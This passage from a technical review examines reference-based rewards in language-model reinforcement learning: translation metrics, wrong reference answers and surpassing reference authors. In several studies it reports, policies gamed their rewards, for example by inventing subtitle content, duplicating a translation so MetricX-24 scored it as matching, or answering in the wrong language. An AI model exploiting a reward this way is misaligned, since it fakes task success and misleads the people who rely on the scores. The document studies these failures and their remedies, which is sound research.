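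Pombal and colleagues propose replacing the suspect metric's score with a prediction from a small model. They train the model to predict that score from several other metrics, using only systems that the suspect metric never influenced. For a majority of the language pairs in a 2024 competition, the predicted scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics did. Pombal and colleagues expect training on a metric to distort its scores less than using it to pick outputs directly, but nobody has measured the difference for reinforcement learning.

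### Invented subtitles and the wrong language

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained its reward model to tell strong translations from weak ones. The task was to translate informal Chinese video subtitles into English, in groups of ten sentences. GPT-4o wrote the strong translations, and the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote the weak ones. The reward model separated them with 99.5% accuracy. During GRPO, however, the policy began to add things that nobody in the video had said, and the reward kept rising. The reward model had been trained only on the policy's early mistakes, so it didn't detect the new ones.

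The remedy was to stop after each round, collect the policy's latest translations and retrain the reward model to distinguish them from GPT-4o's. The table shows the results, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | GPT-4o's rating | COMETKiwi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
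| Second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Retraining the reward model helped the policy outperform fine-tuning in the second round. In the third round, GPT-4o's rating fell while the COMETKiwi score rose, so retraining had not solved the problem. GPT-4o's ratings may also favor translations that resemble its own.

In a second experiment on standard translation data, the researchers also trained the reward model to predict each translation's BLEU score. They used references to compute the BLEU scores for training, but the reward model didn't need them to score new translations. After three rounds of English to Chinese training, the policy reached a BLEU score of 39.39 with this addition and 30.14 without it, compared with 31.50 before training. COMETKiwi was also slightly higher with the addition (72.60 against 71.91). For English to German, which wasn't in the training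 data, COMETKiwi fell more with the addition (from 71.53 to 68.74) than without it (to 69.81).

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained without references because many of their 101 languages have few translated texts. The reward was a quality estimate from MetricX-24, which the policies learned to exploit in several ways. A very small model wrote its translation twice, and MetricX-24 treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly answered in the wrong language.

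Liu and colleagues added two checks. A language detector gives the lowest possible reward to any output in the wrong language. The second check uses embeddings to pair words in the source with words in the translation, then computes an F1 score, which falls if the translation leaves out or adds words.

| Reward for LLaMAX3 | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
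| None (before training) | 7.67% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| Quality estimate | 92.43% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| Quality estimate and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| Quality estimate and both checks | 4.44% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The references average 62 tokens and were used only for evaluation. The BLEU and XCOMET columns cover translation into seven languages, and the XCOMET scores include a penalty for the wrong language. BLEU showed that the translations were still getting worse despite the language check, because they contained too much extra text. XCOMET alone would have made the check seem sufficient.

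Human raters confirmed the final improvement. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42% of comparisons and the original model's in about 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%.

### What carries over to longer answers

The word-pairing check works because a source sentence determines nearly everything that its translation should contain, whereas a question determines much less of its answer. The patient who asked about a hepatitis test didn't mention antibodies, vaccination or how long IgM remains detectable, so no program could find those points by pairing words in the answer with words in the question. They have to come from the reference or the judge's own knowledge. Dropping the reference from a reward therefore loses much more on a medical answer than on a translation.

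References are also easier to match in translation than in essay writing. Two good translations of a sentence differ mainly in wording, which learned metrics can allow for, while two good essays may make different arguments. Success with BLEURT or COMET in translation is therefore weak evidence that a similar metric would score essays fairly.

The failures in translation carry over to free-form answers more readily than the successes. BLEURT accepted the hotel review without using the source, and PrefBERT, the scorer trained on rated long answers, has a similar design. A developer can test such a scorer with mismatched references and count near-identical answers. Retraining the reward model between rounds, as in *RIVAL*, also suits long answers because it needs fresh answers from the policy but no new references.

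Google's finding that higher BLEU scores didn't lead to better human ratings applies best to models already good at their task. A BLEU reward also helped weak models most on general requests, and in translation it brought small gains on familiar data and much larger ones in a new domain.

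## Errors in the reference answers

In practice, many reference answers are incorrect, and even a comparer that works perfectly will reward the policy for repeating their mistakes. Audits of several widely used datasets have found faults in 11% to 62% of the items. Researchers disagree about how much these faults harm training, and nearly all the training experiments use short answers.

### Four kinds of fault

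| Fault | Example | What a perfect comparer rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | A physician writes "years" instead of "months" | The mistake |
| Outdated | An answer from 2005 says the solar system has nine planets | The old answer |
| Incomplete | The reference gives one of an equation's two solutions | One correct answer but not the other |
| Different reading | The reference ranks cities by metropolitan area, but the user meant the cities themselves | The answer to another question |

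Wrong or outdated references push the policy toward false answers. When a reference is incomplete or assumes a different reading of the question, an answer that matches it can still be true, and the main harm is that other correct answers lose credit.

The categories overlap. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, is about speeding up language models by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai, Wang and colleagues changed it to exactly 1 in *HLE-Verified* (2026), as the mathematics implies. They class the original as wrong, though it would be a fair answer to a question about real hardware.

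Incomplete references may be the most common fault in everyday question answering. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers by whether they matched a reference produced 71 errors. Five were wrong answers marked correct. The other 66 were correct answers marked wrong, mostly because the reference was incomplete.

### What one wrong point does to the reward

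The physician's answer about the hepatitis test makes roughly six points: what IgM is, which virus it targets, when it appears, how long it lasts, that vaccination can also produce it, and what a non-reactive result means. Suppose the physician had written that IgM lasts three to six years instead of three to six months, and that the reward is the F1 score over matching points.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
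| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes all six points, including the error | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repeats the error but omits a correct point | 1 | 5/6 | 0.91 |
| Omits the duration | 1 | 5/6 | 0.91 |
| Makes all six points and corrects the error | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |

The only fully correct and complete answer scores lowest. If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the one that contains the error would have an advantage of +1.48, and the one that corrects it would have an advantage of −1.35.

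A good starting model offers some protection. With β = 0.04, the odds of copying the error rather than correcting it are about 64 times higher under the optimal policy than under the starting model. If the right and wrong durations were the only two answers, a model that initially gave the wrong one once for every thousand times it gave the right one would end up giving the wrong one about 6% of the time.

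A cruder comparison method would do less harm here. BLEU gives almost the same score to an answer that says "months" as to one that says "years", so the policy learns little about the duration whether the reference is right or wrong. With a careful language model judge, the policy learns more of what the expert wrote, including the mistakes.

### How often references are wrong

In 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 29% of the reference answers. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the reference answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid.

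The exam's developers then ran their own review, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The process involved several reviewers, and counting every question to which even one of them objected would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The developers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam.

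The selection process probably increased the error rate. The developers accepted questions that leading models failed, but a correct answer is also marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models solve 80% of the rest. The filter keeps nearly all the faulty questions and only a fifth of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. Selecting hard prompts for reinforcement learning carries the same risk, which is why Ma and colleagues dropped questions that Gemini always got wrong.

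Zhai and colleagues audited the entire exam. They left 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions fixed formatting or the accompanying explanation, so not all of the 73% of items that were revised or marked uncertain had wrong answers. On the items where they changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and the other models they tested gained 30 to 40 points. Models also helped with the audit, so some corrections may lean toward answers that models tend to give.

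Errors can be even more common in routine data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 training items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and 372 items (62%) needed correcting. Gupta and Joshi cite lower error rates in other data, 11% for the reference solutions in a standard programming test and about 20% for the labels in a collection of graded mathematical reasoning steps.

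### A model of random errors

Random errors in a pass-or-fail reward weaken the learning signal, as an earlier example showed. If ρ+ (the false-positive rate) is the chance that a wrong answer passes and ρ− (the false-negative rate) is the chance that a correct one fails, the signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further adjustment. When J is zero, the policy learns nothing about correctness, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. The two kinds of error have somewhat different effects at the same J. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-generation study in which policies trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

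Suppose that 20% of the references are wrong, the comparer is perfect, and the policy is equally accurate whether the reference is right or wrong. Suppose also that when the reference is wrong, half of the policy's wrong answers match it. Over the whole dataset, ρ− is then 0.2 and ρ+ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so J is 0.7. Random errors at these rates would weaken the signal by 30% on every question, and longer training could largely make up for it.

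Wrong references concentrate their errors on particular questions rather than spreading them in this way. On the 80% of questions with a sound reference, J is 1. On the others, every correct answer fails and half the wrong ones pass, so J = 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The average is still 0.7, but each question with a wrong reference pushes the policy toward a particular mistake every time it comes up. More training reinforces those mistakes instead of averaging them out. The mistakes probably spread more to other questions when many references share one misconception than when their errors are unrelated.

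### The dispute over wrong labels

Several studies concluded that reinforcement learning works well despite wrong reference answers, which this literature calls noisy labels. Zhu and Kang cite a study by Shao and colleagues that tested models on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. A model trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

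Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 answers that were labeled wrong in Shao and colleagues' data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the answers, and a program had marked them as different from the reference. Eight of the 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference gave only one, and in other cases the program failed to recognize that two expressions were equivalent.

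To clean the whole set, the researchers then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used a rule-based checker and GPT-5 to compare the supposedly wrong answers with that list, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the items and left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on incorrect references gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, across MATH-500 and two families of mathematics competitions. The scores were about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong references did less harm, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong.

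Zhu and Kang used the database queries to test the effect of errors that people had made naturally. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original 600 items or the corrected ones, then tested them on separate questions whose references had also been corrected. The models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

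Five modified versions of GRPO didn't recover the losses in mathematics. When half the references were wrong, all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct data. One of them was designed for noisy rewards and received the true error rate, but that rate doesn't identify which references are wrong.

Gupta and Joshi explain the disagreement by the type of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards on randomly chosen questions, which did not consistently reward any particular mistake. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment, the wrong references were mistakes that the model itself already tended to make. During training, the model received 149% more reward on the wrong references than on the correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

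In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the reference answers with either text that the model would almost never write or wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model scored 24.8.

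| Share of wrong references | Answers the model almost never gives | The model's own wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The policy learns nothing from a wrong reference that none of its samples match. If the reference repeats one of the policy's own mistakes, some samples do match it, and training reinforces the mistake. The difference between the two cases is large at 10% and 90% but small in between, though some of this variation may be chance because there were so few training problems.

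Random references can also make a policy worse. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, the policy ended up well below its starting score. One possible reason is that a single lucky match in a group of 16 answers gets an advantage of about 3.9, so these rare matches produce very strong updates.

The two sides' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost nearly 4 points on MATH-500 when 40% of the rewards were reversed, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 when 50% of the references were wrong. Lv and colleagues called this robust, while Zhu and Kang called it destructive. MATH-500 is also a doubtful test for such claims, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to have seen its problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the model could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8%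 for Llama-3.1-8B. The database results are stronger evidence that ordinary human errors matter, because they come from several large models and a corrected test.

### Longer references

These experiments score answers as either right or wrong. But when a reference is long, one wrong point usually affects only part of the score, so the answer still earns credit for the rest. This protection weakens as training succeeds. Once every sampled answer makes the five correct points about hepatitis, the answers differ only in whether they repeat the error, and GRPO turns that difference into a full-sized update.

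No published experiment seems to have trained a model on long references with known errors to measure their effect. Zhu and Kang leave open-ended answers to future work. The closest evidence is a study of grading criteria that Gupta and Joshi describe. Reversing the meaning of the criteria lowered the trained policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm. That fits the distinction between wrong and incomplete references, but reversing every criterion is far more extreme than one mistake in six.

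In medical summarization, long references often contain claims that the policy has no way to know. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two medical students check 100 doctor-written patient summaries against the hospital notes supplied as input. The students found 286 unsupported facts. Most weren't mistakes by the doctors, who often knew things that the notes didn't mention. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) finds the same problem in reference summaries averaging 370 tokens, and lists missing notes and events on the day of discharge among the causes.

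A policy can match a reference fact that the notes don't support only by guessing it. Suppose a reference has six points and the notes support five. An answer with just those five has an F1 of 0.91. Adding a guess raises it to 1.00 if the guess matches and lowers it to 0.83 if not, so guessing raises the expected F1 when the chance of a match is above about 45%. Stock advice, such as seeing the family doctor in two weeks, might well have a higher chance than that. If the reward is based on recall alone, a guess never lowers it.

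Hegselmann and colleagues tested the effect with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 2 on either 100 original summaries or versions of them without the unsupported facts. On 20 new cases, training on the cleaned summaries lowered the average number of unsupported facts per summary from 2.60 to 1.55 without increasing the number of key facts left out. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a modest amount of cleaning can help.

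### Auditing and collecting more references

Checking the references addresses the cause, and Gupta and Joshi note that it was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments. But checking is slow. The two annotators in Hegselmann and colleagues' study each spent 70 hours on 200 summaries, or 42 minutes of combined work per summary. Writing a *K-QA* reference took about two hours.

Model answers can help reviewers choose which items to check first. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times, and experts reviewed the cases where the models clearly disagreed with the reference. Confident disagreement is a particularly useful sign of an error, because on items whose question or answer was later corrected, models had often had high confidence in answers that the original key marked wrong.

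Long references need checking sentence by sentence. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) found that few hospital summaries were free of unsupported terms. Discarding every faulty reference would leave little to train on, so the paper recommends revising individual sentences.

Several independent references can also help, depending on how the reward combines them. If three physicians each have a 10% chance of getting a point wrong, independently of one another, at least two will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote on each point removes most errors. If the reward instead takes the best match with any reference, as RLVRR does, an answer can earn credit for repeating any one physician's error, and there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three is wrong. Voting is therefore better when references contain errors, but it could discard a correct point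 that only one physician thought to mention, so taking the best match is better when references are incomplete.

It is hard to guarantee that reference answers are independent of one another. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The reference says one hour, but Skarlinski and colleagues concluded that this limit applies only to vials and that ampules are for immediate use. They suspect that a misleading presentation slide caused the error, and report that AI research tools often repeat the error. Several references drawn from such tools could therefore agree and all be wrong.

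### Letting the model or the judge disagree

Yang and colleagues correct references during training. After a few passes through the data, their method replaces a reference with the policy's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and its share of the samples is rising. With half the references wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong references were answers the model almost never gives, and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were the model's own mistakes. More than 90% of the answers selected this way were correct.

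Dropping questions with suspect reference answers worked less well. A standard filter from image classification keeps the examples with the lowest training loss, assuming that wrong labels are harder to fit. When the model's own mistakes were used as reference answers, this filter lowered the score from 35.5 to 18.1. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means that every answer in the group received the same reward, so the filter keeps questions from which the model learns nothing.

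Replacing references relies on the model being trained to be right more often than the reference when the two disagree. Yang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong reference. This is least likely to hold where an expert knows something the model doesn't, and in those cases the method could erase what the model was supposed to learn from the reference. When 90% of the references were replaced by the model's own mistakes, the method recovered only 3.4 points. The method also needs answers that can be counted, so a long answer would require voting on its separate claims.

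The remaining option is to let a language model judge overrule the reference, which developers usually forbid. The judge's instructions for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rule out solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. Judges don't always follow such instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different names or entities and found that judges often ignored the new reference when it conflicted with their stored knowledge. Overruling the reference in this way would protect a policy from some wrong references, but only where the judge's knowledge is correct.

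*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested the effect of relying on the judge's own knowledge by having it answer the question first and then use that answer as a guide for grading. The judge got better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer was right, but when its own answer was wrong, it graded less accurately and could penalize correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

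A safer design gives the judge outside evidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* recommends accepting answers that match the reference and checking the others against independently retrieved facts. On 26 answers that were correct but didn't match, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. This design helps when references are incomplete, but it can't catch an answer that matches a wrong reference, because matching answers aren't checked against the facts. In training, the policy might also learn to write answers that don't match the reference but persuade the judge. Having an expert review a sample of the cases where the judge overruled the reference would help catch this and correct some of the references.

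## Whether a model can surpass the author of its references

Even a fully correct reference can limit what a model learns. Under most reference-matching rewards, the reference itself gets the highest possible score, so a better answer can at best tie with it. This suggests that training can't produce a model better than the author of its references, though the argument has several exceptions. The limit also matters little until the model gets close to the author's level. Direct tests are rare because most studies train small models on references from much larger ones.

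### Why a better answer can score lower

Suppose an answer to a question could make ten valid points, and the reference makes six of them. The reward is the F1 score over matching points, and the comparer makes no mistakes. In the last column, the four answers form one GRPO group.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reference's six points | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.50 |
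| All ten valid points | 6/10 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.12 |
| Three of the reference's points | 1 | 3/6 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| Two of the reference's points | 1 | 2/6 | 0.50 | −1.27 |

The ten-point answer is the most complete, but it earns a quarter less reward than the six-point answer. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the six-point answer over the ten-point one by exp(0.25/0.04), or about 520. A model that started out writing the ten-point answer a hundred times as often would, after training, write the six-point answer about five times as often, leaving out four correct points.

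The limit matters less while the policy is weak. In this group, the ten-point answer still scores slightly above average because the other two answers are worse. The penalty for extra points becomes the main factor in the scores once most samples cover what the reference covers.

A judge's instructions can include the same penalty. The RefEval prompt from Shi and colleagues, the most accurate in their tests, includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. The judge in *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of questions about company filings, penalizes only direct contradictions, because it can't check whether extra claims are supported without the source documents. Under that rule, the ten-point answer would tie with the reference, and so would an answer that added four invented points.

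### Where the argument fails

The limit applies only to what the comparer scores. If a program checks only the final answer, a policy can use a better method than the author's without losing reward.

References are also often better than their author's usual work. Physicians spent about two hours on each *K-QA* answer, and each Principia reference is GPT-OSS-120B's most common answer across eight attempts. A policy that learns to match such references on the first attempt does better than the author usually does.

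A policy can also outperform every author of its references if their mistakes differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. After fine-tuning on text from 100 such experts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of queries correctly when it always chose the most probable next token. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a model trained on chess transcripts sometimes played better than all the players in its data, which they also attribute to differences in the players' mistakes.

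Reinforcement learning can produce this effect without changing how the model samples. Suppose 20 of 100 authors answer a question correctly, the other 80 each give a different wrong answer, and the reward is 1 for matching a randomly chosen author. The average reward is 0.20 for the correct answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the correct answer over any particular wrong one by exp(0.19/0.04), or about 116. SFT on the same answers trains the model toward odds of 20 to 1.

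When authors share a misconception, averaging their answers doesn't help, and the experts who know a subject need to write more of the answers about it. Abreu and colleagues prove a version of this for two experts, showing that the model can beat both only if, on average, the expert with the better answer to a question is also more likely to answer it. Cardiologists should therefore write the references about hearts and dermatologists the references about skin, because assigning questions at random would lose this advantage.

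A model can also combine facts from different authors. If one reference names the town where a person was born and another says which country that town is in, a model may learn to name the person's country of birth, though neither author knew it. Abreu and colleagues also tested such two-step questions, but all their experiments used supervised training on short, formulaic sentences. These experiments show how a model could surpass its reference authors on long answers, but not how often it does.

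Shi and colleagues found that judges benefited only slightly from combining references by different models. They had each judge compare two answers several times, each time with a reference from a different leading model, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy on four datasets rose from 78.2% with a single reference to 78.9%. Showing a judge three references at once gave 76.2% at best.

Finally, a judge may accept an answer that is better than the reference because the judge doesn't fully follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* treats this as a failure and suggests fine-tuning judges on examples where they must follow the reference even when it conflicts with their parametric knowledge. That would help when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, but it would also make judges more likely to reject a policy's answer when it improves on the reference.

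### How much the author's ability matters

A reference helps a judge most when its author is much more capable than the judge. The table shows how often judges in Shi and colleagues' tests chose the same answer as people, with and without a reference from GPT-4o.

| Judge | Without a reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% |
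| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% |

Qwen2.5-14B was an exception to this pattern and did slightly worse with the reference. References from weaker models helped less. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B was right 85.6% of the time with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with those from a 12-billion-parameter model and 83.4% with those from an older 7-billion-parameter one. Without any reference, it was right 83.2% of the time.

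Even strong judges benefit from human corrections to references. Shi and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references for a set of deliberately misleading pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with its own uncorrected references and 88.4% with the corrected ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 85.3%, 86.7% and 88.6%.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at why good references help. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with long worked answers, at about an hour per pair, and then marked six models' answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and had language models judge the same answers. The table shows the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the experts on questions that GPT-4o could answer.

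| Reference given to the judge | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the top two rows overlap, so whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it. When GPT-4o chose between two answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, its agreement with the experts was 0.86 with a human reference but 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Qwen2.5-7B with human references could judge more accurately than GPT-4o without them. These answers were long, but the questions were designed to have clear right answers, and the study didn't train a model on the judgments.

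The ability of the model that writes the references is linked more loosely to the results of training than to how well BLEU agrees with users' votes. When Chang and colleagues measured this agreement, references from strong models gave more than 72%, but those from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave only 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with references from five models. The correlation between the agreement score for each model's references and the results of training with them was 0.34, which they call moderately strong, but with only five models it could easily be due to chance. Training with references from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average score of 41.9, compared with 41.2 for DeepSeek-V3's references and 42.4 for Claude's.

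Shi and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated their self-judging experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with references from a weaker author.

| Author | Reference shown to the judge | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Using references from the weaker author lowered scores by almost 29 points on AlpacaEval but by only 0.4 on Arena-Hard when the reference was visible. Most of the AlpacaEval gap was already there after fine-tuning. The Arena-Hard result is harder to explain and would be worth trying to replicate.

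### Trained models compared with their authors

In one case in the BLEU experiment, a model seems to have surpassed the author of its references. The Qwen model trained on references from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 41.9 on the four benchmarks, compared with 40.1 for Llama itself.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (author) | Qwen2.5-7B trained on its references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 65.7 | 68.7 |
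| Arena-Hard v1 | 24.9 | 23.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| WildBench | 64.2 | 63.2 |

The lead is small and comes from two of the four tests. It is still informative because BLEU gives the top score to an exact copy of the reference. Qwen2.5-7B probably had abilities that Llama lacked, since its developer's chat version averages 51.2. Training on Llama's answers may have taught it to respond properly to requests, which let it apply what it already knew to new questions.

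The two models Shi and colleagues trained scored well below DeepSeek-V3, which generated their references. Their best results were 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 74.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 84.8 and 94.9 for DeepSeek-V3. This is little evidence about whether a model can surpass the source of its references, because models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would probably fall short of DeepSeek-V3 under any reward.

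Scoring by criteria can make the reward depend less on the reference's author, because the criteria may cover more than the reference does. To measure the reference's contribution, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write criteria for medical questions with and without it. The policy trained with reference-based criteria scored 35.9% on HealthBench, and the one trained with criteria written without the reference scored 32.0%. A policy trained with a judge that had neither criteria nor a reference scored 23.9%, so about two thirds of the 12-point gain didn't require a reference.

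The remaining 3.9 points are evidence that references contain useful knowledge that the model writing the criteria didn't supply by itself. In a separate test, language models had to tell an answer approved by a medical practitioner from a deliberately worsened version. They were most accurate when given criteria written with references, less accurate with criteria written without references, and least accurate with no criteria.

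### Strong models trained by weaker ones

Burns and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a strong model could learn from a weaker one and surpass it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarizes their finding that GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from GPT-2, did better than GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and mainly learns from the weak labels which task to perform.

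Such experiments compare three models. A weak supervisor learns from correct labels, a strong student learns from the supervisor's labels, and a second copy of the strong model learns from the correct labels. If they score 60%, 70% and 80%, the student has surpassed its supervisor but closed only half the gap to what it could have achieved with correct labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies this setup to reward models and warns that gains on familiar data may not carry over when people's preferences differ from those in training.

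Weak-to-strong results are encouraging for training on references from weaker authors, but most of them come from training on labels. A student can use its own knowledge to arrive at a label, whereas a reference paragraph also specifies which points to include and how to word them. A strict comparer therefore penalizes the student more often for using what it knows.

A weak teacher can also help without serving as the target. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses an independent correctness check as the reward, and the weak teacher only changes the size of the updates that the check supports. The teacher therefore speeds up learning without changing which policies training would converge to. In tests on mathematics, logic, code and visual tool use, students reached higher scores in fewer updates than with existing methods, and their style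 stayed closer to that of models trained with the check alone than to the teacher's. The method depends on having such a check, which long answers usually lack.

### Rewards for beating the reference

A developer can treat the reference as an opponent instead of a target. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, did this to train agents that search the web and write long reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a reference report for each task, and a judge scored both reports side by side on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed the instructions. If J is a report's weighted score, between 0 and 1, the result is

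J(new report) / (J(new report) + J(reference))

A reward above 0.5 means the new report scored higher than the reference. If the reference scores 0.8, a new report that scores 0.6 gets a reward of 0.43, one that scores 0.8 gets 0.50, and one that scores 0.95 gets 0.54.

A weak policy would learn very little from a reward for wins alone, because it would lose nearly every comparison. Xie and colleagues instead convert the result into one of several reward levels. Such a reward stops increasing once a report reaches the top level. If that level began at a score of 0.5, a report much better than the reference would earn no more than one that equaled it.

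The finished 35-billion-parameter agent scored 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of OpenAI's deep research system. This result can't be credited to the comparison alone, because the agent also went through two earlier training stages and received a separate reward for factual accuracy.

*Echo-N1* (2025) uses a similar reward for conversations that call for empathy, the probability that a reward model prefers the new answer to a fixed reference. The policy still began to exploit the reward model, but later, after about 4,000 samples compared with about 3,000 when it was trained on the reward model's raw score.

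The standard way to get such a probability is to subtract the reference's score from the answer's and apply σ, the function that PrefBERT uses to keep its scores between 0 and 1. If *Echo-N1* does this, the reference can't change how the reward ranks two answers to the same prompt. It does limit how much the policy gains by raising a score that is already well above the reference's, since answers that score 1, 4 and 6 points above the reference get rewards of 0.73, 0.98 and 0.998. This may be why the exploitation started later.

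When the reward no longer depends on resembling the reference, the judge's ability becomes the limit. A report can win because it is better or because the judge misses its flaws. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious problem on questions the judge can't answer, especially if the only reference comes from a weaker author.

### Raising the standard during training

A fixed opponent becomes less useful once the policy usually wins. One alternative is to compare the policy's answers with each other. In one method that Yang and colleagues tested against their tournaments, a judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its win rate. The average win rate is always one half, so the standard rises as the policy improves.

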